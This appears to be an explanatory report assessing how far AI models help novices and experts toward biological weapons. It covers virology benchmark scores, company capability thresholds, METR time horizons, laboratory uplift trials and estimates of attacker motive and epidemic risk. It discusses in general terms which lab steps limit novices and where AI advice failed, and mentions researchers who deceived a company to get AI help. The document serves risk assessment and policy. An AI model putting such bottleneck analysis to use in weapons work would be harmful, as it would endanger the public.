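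Scores have since risen further. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61%, nearly three times the expert baseline and about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. It did equally well on VCT-v2, a version of the test that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the high scores. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, the model did slightly better than its predecessor in one area and worse in two. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological capability.

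These scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer, and SecureBio got them from a version with some safeguards turned off. They measure the knowledge in the model, which is more than an ordinary user could get from it.

The VCT has become less useful for dating the later thresholds because the leading models now all score far above virologists. It was informative when some models scored below virologists and others above, but it can't distinguish a model that could guide a beginner through months of work from one that only gives excellent answers. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's work in 2025, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

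### What developers have said about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each define two capability thresholds, levels of skill at which they think the risk changes in kind. OpenAI calls the lower one "High", and Anthropic called it "CBRN-3" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches this threshold, which is the post's second level, when it can substantially help a novice, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon.

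The upper thresholds, OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CBRN-4", correspond roughly to the third level, but a model could meet one without meeting the other. "Critical" covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that could do all the work itself if someone connected it to laboratory equipment. "CBRN-4" covered a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with its own expert teams.

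In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the tier that corresponds to CBRN-3. It called this a precaution, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI began treating its models as High that summer. When it released GPT-5, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

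Both companies had said only that they couldn't rule out their models helping a novice make a weapon, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models could. The tests are better at showing that this danger is absent than that it is present. A model that gives bad advice about failed experiments can't guide a beginner through them, so a low score is good evidence of safety in this respect. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't establish the danger, because a beginner also needs to describe the problem properly, follow the advice and keep going for months. Models can therefore spend a long time at a level where the tests support neither conclusion.

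Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give a novice real help. The company is right to add safeguards, because it can't rule out the danger and the possible harm is so large. But by its own estimate, the model probably doesn't have the ability. A forecaster who used the date the company announced the safeguards as the date the ability arrived would probably be too early.

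The post cites a forecast that gave a 37% chance of Anthropic announcing an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025, although the company had adopted ASL-3 safeguards months earlier. Presumably the forecasters didn't expect these precautionary safeguards to count.

It is also hard to say how much help is "substantial". In a test by Anthropic, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote attack plans that scored 2.53 times as high as those by people with only the internet. The company had set a fivefold increase as the threshold for significant risk. The research group Epoch AI found this threshold confusing because the internet-only group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold.

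Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judges that the two, which are the same model with different safeguards, have "CB-1 capabilities". Under Anthropic's renamed thresholds, this means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. This is a clear change from 2025, when the company said only that it couldn't exclude the possibility. Nobody can check the judgment directly, because that would require having a novice make a weapon.

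The same document puts the model below CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, though "with some uncertainty". Anthropic considers rare expert talent the main limit on developing such weapons, and a model reaches CB-2 when it can functionally replace that talent. This test differs from CBRN-4, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. CB-2 also looks more demanding than the post's third level. A model that saved an expert months of work on a new agent would surely be providing what the post calls advanced support, but it might still not replace the rare specialist the project needs.

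OpenAI has been adding tests of research ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three. In the first, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and graders score novelty separately from accuracy. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. The first two are OpenAI's own exploratory tests, and an outside firm, Sequitur Research, ran the third. These tests are closer than questions about failed experiments to what an expert would want from AI, but doing well on them wouldn't by itself mean a model had reached Critical.

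### Dating the expert threshold from software

The post's author found few tests of whether AI could help experts develop something new, and their results were unclear. For the third date, the author therefore used a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more reliably.

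GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and horizons had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach eight hours in about April 2026, after slightly less than two doublings. The 80% horizon had usually been about a quarter as long, so it would need two more doublings, or eight more months, and would reach eight hours in December 2026. The author then assumed that a model able to complete an expert's full day of work fairly reliably could give experts advanced support in biology.

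The software part of this forecast has held up well. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, two months before the forecast's date for reaching eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model had probably, though not certainly, passed eight hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but soon thought that was much too low.

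The third date depends on the 80% horizon. According to a METR report cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this was about 1.5 hours for public models in February and March 2026, with a range from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. That is an eighth of the 50% horizon, whereas the post assumed a quarter. By November horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in just under nine months, around the end of November 2026. The two ends of METR's range give dates of about September 2026 and early 2027. The post assumed a slightly slower pace and too high a ratio, but these errors largely cancel out.

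METR judged that in early 2026 companies' unreleased models could already complete tasks that take human experts three to four hours, with an 80% success rate. At that success rate, those models would therefore have reached eight-hour tasks around the summer.

Measurements at this level are rough. METR warned that its older set of tasks was unreliable above 16 hours, and the new set relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take. In the title of their update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers of the spring results rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate.

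Two reanalyses suggest that these problems don't greatly change the date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about four months at the current pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) argues that equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, because going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But this mainly affects tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and the post extrapolated from well above that range.

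### Why programming may be a poor guide to biology

The author called time horizons "at best very weak proxies" for biological risk. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. A programmer can often see within seconds whether code works, but a virology experiment can take days or weeks, and when it fails there may be nothing to show why. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

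Even within computing, models do much worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that the horizon at 80% success on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam calculates that the METR-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. So the leading models were near the post's eight-hour mark on tidy benchmark tasks but failed more than a fifth of the time on real 20-minute tasks.

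If biology is more like the real work than the benchmark, the third date would move to mid-2028, since making up a 33-fold difference takes about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. It could be later still, because Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

But an eight-hour horizon may be more than an expert needs. A virologist can break a project into short questions, throw away the bad answers and use the good ones. A model that reliably solves 15-minute problems gives that virologist a lot of help, even if it could never run the project. The post says "significant support" is hard to define, and by this lower standard experts may have had it before late 2026.

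METR's newest tasks are closer to the hard part of research. Several require judgment that a computer can't score, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own work. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline and every model a year earlier had been clearly inadequate. Someone trying to develop a new pathogen would constantly have to judge which approaches were promising. This is a reason to expect models to replace expert talent later than the software trend suggests, though perhaps not much later.

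### Designed viruses and proteins

Direct evidence also comes from biology. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* cites recent work in which AI tools generated 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates. These viruses infect only bacteria, so they were no danger to people, but they showed that AI can write a complete viral genome that works.

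The evidence that AI could design a new human pathogen is weaker. Specialists chose the starting point, built the designs and tested them. Testing a bacterial virus is quick, so researchers can try many designs and keep the few that work. No comparably easy test shows whether a virus would spread from person to person.

Those researchers used specialised biological design tools, which *AI and Biological Risk* left for a later post. If the third level includes such tools, AI was already helping experts with new biology in 2025, at least for harmless viruses. If the level covers only general-purpose models, as intended in the post, whether AI has reached it depends on how well those models can do design work or run the tools.

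AI agents' skill with biological tools has grown quickly. Mueller and Donoughe report that in SecureBio's 2025 tests, agents could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent on projects with several steps. By late 2026, SecureBio was testing whether agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards built copies that achieved between 78% and 107% of the published tools' benchmark scores, so on some tasks its copy outperformed the original.

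Rebuilding a published tool falls far short of designing a virus that can infect a person, reproduce and spread. But a general model that can rebuild such a tool could let virologists with no training in computing use design tools.

### How the four dates have held up

The first date was right by the post's own indicators. Models outperformed most virologists on the VCT, biologists were using AI routinely, and OpenAI had said that o3 and o4-mini could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". The author thought open models had probably passed this level too. But the bar is low, because a model could meet all three indicators and hardly change a terrorist group's chance of success.

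The second date, late 2025, was probably a little early. Both companies had taken precautions by August 2025, but they did so while unsure whether their models had reached the threshold, and the laboratory trial with models from that summer found no significant benefit for novices. In January 2026, Amodei thought models were probably approaching this level, and by September Anthropic judged that its best model had reached it. Models therefore most likely crossed the threshold in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic is right, the interval between this threshold and superintelligence had begun by then, although its safeguards were meant to stop attackers from getting the model's help.

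The author named two indicators for the third date, late 2026: credible reports of new biological discoveries that AI had made possible, and reports from leading developers that they had reached the threshold. The designed viruses meet the first. On the second, Anthropic judged in September that its model fell short, under a stricter definition than the post's. Late 2026 looks about right if the third level means saving experts a lot of work, but too early if it means replacing rare experts.

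Nobody can grade the fourth date yet. The author imagined an expert virologist guiding a few biology graduates through new research, communicating only by phone, email and video. That would be very difficult but not impossible, and an AI that could do it might be close to AGI. The author's median for AGI was 2028, with great uncertainty. The fourth date cannot be earlier than the third, because a model that could lead novices through new research could also help an expert with it.

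If the author is right that this ability comes just before AGI, and superintelligence follows soon after, people will have little time to misuse it. For most of the time before superintelligence, the danger would come from novices working with known agents and experts working on new ones.

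## Whether AI help carries over into laboratory work

The early dates for AI helping novices rest on the assumption that a model with expert-level answers can enable a beginner to do expert-level work. Researchers test this with uplift trials, in which one group gets an AI model, another gets only ordinary tools such as web search, and both attempt the same task. The uplift is the difference between their results. In most of these trials, participants have produced written plans or answers, which are cheaper and safer to collect than laboratory results.

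### Plans on paper

RAND ran an early trial in 2023 and published it in January 2024. Twelve teams spent 80 hours each planning a biological attack, according to *Bioweapons*, an online research report. Some teams could use a language model and others had only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been significant. The models also had their safeguards on, and their refusals hindered the participants.

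In the same month, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic presented its 2025 trial as an update to the earlier null result because models had improved so much since late 2023. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some of them with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's. *Claude 4*, a technical primer, gives the average scores as 63% with the model and 25% without it, each plus or minus 13 percentage points.

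Ho and Berg (2025) criticised Anthropic's fivefold threshold in their Epoch AI article, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and also found it unclear where the figure came from. But according to *Claude 4*, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, and considered the risk acceptable if the increase was no more than 2.8 times. A group could reach that threshold by scoring 70%, only seven points above the actual result.

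The trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below either threshold. If the true averages lie anywhere within the stated margins, the increase could be as small as 1.3 times (50% against 38%) or as large as 6.3 times (76% against 12%).

A good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and found no uplift. Even the people without AI did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help. A pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory was also too small to be conclusive.

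### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory test so far is the Active Site trial, whose results surprised most of the people who forecast them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use both AI and the web and 76 to use the web alone. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

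The researchers provided safety training, a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but participants had to find their own method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They couldn't ask anyone for help. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with the safety filters turned off. GPT-5 became available for roughly the last two weeks. The scientists who checked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

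The trial's core was three of its five tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. In these tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. The virus was harmless, could not reproduce by itself and is generally considered easier to make than influenza.

Four people in the AI group and five in the web group finished all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the web group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The rates for the separate tasks come from Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

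| Task | With AI | Web only | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% | +14 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | +3 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive, came closest. If AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead that large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was significant, with 80% of those who had AI succeeding, compared with 63% of those who didn't. This is modest evidence, though, because it is one of many comparisons. The AI group also finished the cell culture task about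 six days sooner.

AI seems to have helped a little at most stages. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and more of the AI group completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA.

They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

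### How much a null result can rule out

Based on pilot work, the trial's designers expected about 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Having 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. Only nine people finished, so the trial had much less statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect.

Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. Since five people in the web group succeeded, about 13 in the AI group would have needed to for the difference to be significant.

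The trial is therefore good evidence against a jump from 7% to 40% and very weak evidence against a doubling. A doubling would matter a lot to a forecaster who thinks most of the risk comes from novices, because twice as many novices could do the work.

The models' age limits what the trial can show about later years. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial who also wrote the risk model discussed earlier, notes in a METR post (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. By the end of 2026, every model in the trial was more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

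The participants had 156 hours and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, while an attacker might have many months. More time would probably raise the success rate with or without AI, so it is hard to say whether the uplift from AI would grow.

The trial's volunteers were paid and mostly students, and it is also unclear how well they represent people who want to cause an epidemic. They were committed enough to come to a laboratory every weekday for eight weeks, and most violent people might not be. But a group could pick its most capable member for the job, and that person might do much better than the average volunteer. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the process into separate, simplified tasks.

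The web group's result may be the most worrying. About one in 15 beginners finished all three core tasks in two months without a teacher or AI. This doesn't necessarily mean they could have made a dangerous virus from start to finish, but it suggests that some novices need less help than the practical-barriers argument assumes.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Whether AI will help more in future depends on why so many people failed. One explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues distinguish three kinds: expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill such as muscle memory, and know-how spread across a team. A chatbot can most easily supply the first, but beginners can't learn physical skill from text alone.

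Cell culture was a good test of hands-on skill because beginners normally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and how to tell by eye whether they are healthy. Hong and colleagues therefore expected the task to be difficult, but 55% of the web group succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn these skills better by watching than by reading. If so, the free web had already made cell culture easier to learn before chatbots arrived.

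Assembling DNA was much harder for participants. Part of the task is done on a computer, where they had to compare genetic sequences and choose which pieces to join. Language models often gave wrong answers on this part, although it is where one might expect them to help most.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much this mattered. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of them used the wrong method.

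That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the physical work could be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41% as an upper limit, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the physical work anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more capable already.

If perfect advice had let all 60 people succeed at the 41% rate, which is an optimistic assumption, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the web group. Bad advice could therefore explain why AI didn't help with this task. It explains less of the result for all three core tasks. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so even if everyone had assembled the DNA, at most 18% could have finished all three, unless the time saved had helped more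 people produce the virus.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the important mistakes earlier models made and handle poorly written questions better. This is good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but the study tested only the models' advice and did not observe beginners following it.

Some of the failures may also have come from how people used AI. In the METR post, Righetti points out that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though the models could have analyzed photographs of failed experiments. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so getting people to use the models more might not have helped.

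AI could also compensate for a person's lack of laboratory skill by directing robots. Transformer reported in early 2026 that "cloud labs", where researchers can run experiments remotely on such robots, were starting to reduce the need for practical skill. Many bioengineering tasks still had too many steps to automate fully.

### Larger gains at a desk

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

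On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Those with AI did better than the average specialist (22%), but even though the test involved no physical work, they did much worse than o3 by itself (44%).

Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that benchmarks usually consist of questions experts wrote in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Transformer describes a similar pattern in exercises by Google and Anthropic, where models sped up experts' research but confused novices by agreeing with them too readily, leaving out detail and giving poor strategic advice.

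Experts may therefore be the first to get dangerous help. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, describes a virology trial that also involved no laboratory work. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.27 out of 1 on average without AI and 0.68 when they used Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. Participants who used Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures in their work, down from 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

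There seems to be no published trial of whether AI helps experts in the laboratory. This is a serious gap, because most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than the one with novices. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define for a task nobody has done before, and the research needs closer oversight because others could misuse it.

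### What each side would need to see

People who think practical barriers will hold see the Active Site result as confirmation, because models that had outscored virologists on a troubleshooting test gave beginners no clear advantage in a real laboratory. Others reply that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for RAND, had reached the stronger conclusion that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

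The trial is evidence against that conclusion for typical novices, though not for unusually able or persistent ones. It gives only limited support to the practical-barriers view. AI's failure to help was clearest in the task where its advice was often wrong, a problem better models can correct. Most beginners also managed cell culture, which was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. But few novices completed virus production or RNA measurement, with or without AI, and nobody has yet shown how much good advice would raise those success rates.

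Repeating the trial with current models would help to settle this. Righetti suggests that an uplift of 15 percentage points would have clear implications for biosecurity policy. If the web group again succeeded about 7% of the time, that uplift would bring the AI group to 22%, nearly four times the odds, and a trial of the same size would probably detect it. Such a result should change the minds of people who think a lack of hands-on experience will stop novices. If instead the models gave correct advice and participants followed it, but still only about 7% finished, people who blame the old models would have to accept that something other than bad advice was holding novices back.

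Forecasters would learn less from a repeat of the study about the risk of an epidemic than about novices' abilities. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues lowered their estimates of novices' abilities much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. That makes sense if they expected much of the danger to come from trained people or from accidents.

As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding capable staff, since adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. He wants trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests in between. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* similarly ranks uplift trials as the strongest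 evidence but defends benchmarks as necessary.

That schedule would work for closed models, because a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected. Righetti acknowledges that it doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

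## How many people would try, and what that does to the estimates

A laboratory trial can measure how many novices AI would enable to make a virus, but not how many would want to. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that very few groups would want to, and he said he would be much more worried if there were ten groups that lacked only the know-how. Nobody has a reliable count. The available evidence is a short list of past attacks, comparisons with other kinds of violence, and some recent cases in which people deceived an AI company.

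### The record of attacks

Terrorists killed nine people with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, five of them with the 2001 anthrax letters, according to a review that Righetti cites. Most of the attackers used anthrax, salmonella or ricin, a plant toxin, and no terrorist has ever started an epidemic with an engineered virus. Batalis told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Governments have killed more people than terrorists have, including hundreds of African nationalists killed by Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1970s.

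Attempts are more common than attacks. One database lists 48 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which an individual sought a biological agent or toxin as a weapon, and ten of these people got one. Only 13 of the 48 cases involved something other than a toxin, and toxins can't spread from person to person.

The true number of attempts is probably higher, since the police don't always publicise plots they have stopped. Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

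Trained biologists are more informative about motive, because many already have the skill. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment. By his figures, about 20,000 of them could make a known virus and release it without anyone stopping them. As far as anyone knows, none has done so to start an epidemic.

That suggests the motive is rare but doesn't show how rare. Suppose 20,000 people had had this ability for 20 years, and each had a 7.5 in a million chance of attacking in any year. We would expect three attacks, but there would still be a 5% chance of none. So the lack of attacks is good evidence only against annual rates above about 7.5 in a million. Righetti assumes 0.3 in a million for this group, and a rate ten times higher would also fit the record.

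The record is even less informative about people without the skill. Someone who thinks making a virus is impossible won't try, however much they want to kill, and so won't appear in any database. Amodei's argument about skill and motive is about these people, and their inaction so far doesn't show what they would do with a capable assistant.

### Signs of intent

Al Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. One likely reason is that a contagious disease would also kill people they consider their own. COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. People acting alone have fewer allies to protect, and Righetti cites research on online communities whose members discuss using disease to reduce the human population.

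Righetti's colleague Rose Hadshar reviewed organisations that had sought unconventional weapons since 1970 and judged which would have pursued a pandemic agent if it had been feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. That is at most seven groups in more than 50 years, far fewer than ten at once.

People who start may also give up. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend at least a month on such a project, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The forecasters he surveyed gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work and 7% after twelve. Most successes would therefore come from the few who persist for a year. To help many more novices succeed, AI would have to speed up the work enough that people who lose interest after three to six months could finish before they quit.

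The newest evidence comes from a threat report by Anthropic (2026) on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes the five biology cases mentioned earlier, in which users hid their countries. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that all five involved researchers. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the researchers also disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts but declined to name the researchers, their countries or the biological agents, partly because it wasn't sure what the researchers were trying to do.

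In one case a scientist wanted help with a grant application. People planning a secret attack have little reason to apply for a grant, so this looks more like institutional research, either for a government weapons programme or for ordinary science in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The five cases show that people with training will deceive a company to get AI help with dangerous biology, but they are poor evidence about lone novices. A company also sees only its own users, so someone working privately with a downloaded model wouldn't appear in such a report.

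### Two earlier forecasts

Specialists were predicting attacks of this kind long before AI could help with them. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, in which 85 specialists estimated the risk of several kinds of attack. News outlets, including CBS News, reported a 50% chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack within five years. Lugar put the risk over ten years at up to 70%.

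In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) couldn't work out where the survey's 50% and 70% came from. If the four risks are independent, the median answers combine to similar figures, 48% and 67%.

| Type of attack | Median, five years | Median, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% |
| Biological, with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% |
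| Chemical, with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% |
| Radiological, affecting much of a city | 25% | 40% |
| At least one of these, if independent | 48% | 67% |

Booker and colleagues say that none of these attacks had happened by 2024. For chemical weapons, that depends on the survey question being only about terrorists, because the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013.

If the medians were right, the chance of none of the four attacks happening was 33% over the first ten years, and about 12% through 2024 if the same rates continued. The specialists were therefore probably too pessimistic overall. The evidence is much weaker for biology alone, because a 20% chance of an attack over ten years implies about a 65% chance of no biological attack by 2024.

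Lugar's staff chose whom to survey, and he wanted to draw attention to the danger. He said the survey wasn't a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most later documents citing it left out that warning.

In 2008 a commission set up by Congress concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency" (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). No such attack followed, but the condition makes the forecast hard to grade, since anyone can credit prevention for the lack of an attack.

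The commission's reasoning resembled some of today's arguments about AI. According to Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says*, it accepted that terrorists lacked the scientific ability but thought they could easily get it from scientists willing to share or sell their knowledge. That didn't happen, perhaps because few groups wanted the ability enough, or because a scientist is hard to recruit and might go to the police. A lack of interest would also be a reason to worry less about AI, but the difficulty of recruiting scientists would not, because anyone can download an open-weight model without trusting another person.

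### Righetti's estimate by hand

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a research organisation, has the most detailed public estimate of how motive and skill combine. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five people, which excludes Aum Shinrikyo and the kind of group Kokotajlo asked about. It counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people.

The AI-assisted estimate assumes that a trial shows AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus within three months, that AI helps such people write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory, and that nobody has added further safeguards. Mid-2025 models came nowhere near the first condition in the Active Site trial, although its tasks were somewhat different.

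Each arrow in the table goes from the baseline figure to the AI-assisted figure. "Science graduates" are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Step | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those whom nobody stops | 67% | 26% | 26% |
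| People able to attack | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Number per million who try each year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that the virus causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Adding up the last row gives 0.16% a year without AI and 1.14% with it.

Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his detailed section gives nearly the same numbers as a success rate. They must be success rates, since he explains that biology PhDs get the higher figure because they are better able to overcome practical obstacles. If the summary's label were correct, about 300,000 people could carry out an attack today, more than three times his published total of 89,000. The summary also gives 33% for the two less skilled groups where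 the detailed tables give 26%. With 33%, the AI-assisted risk would be 1.4%.

Righetti's published estimates of the annual risk are 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). He estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with it (1,200 to 305,000). The hand calculation gives similar risks but different expected deaths. He puts the toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million, so the hand-calculated risk of 0.16% without AI implies about 4,000 deaths a year, twice the published number.

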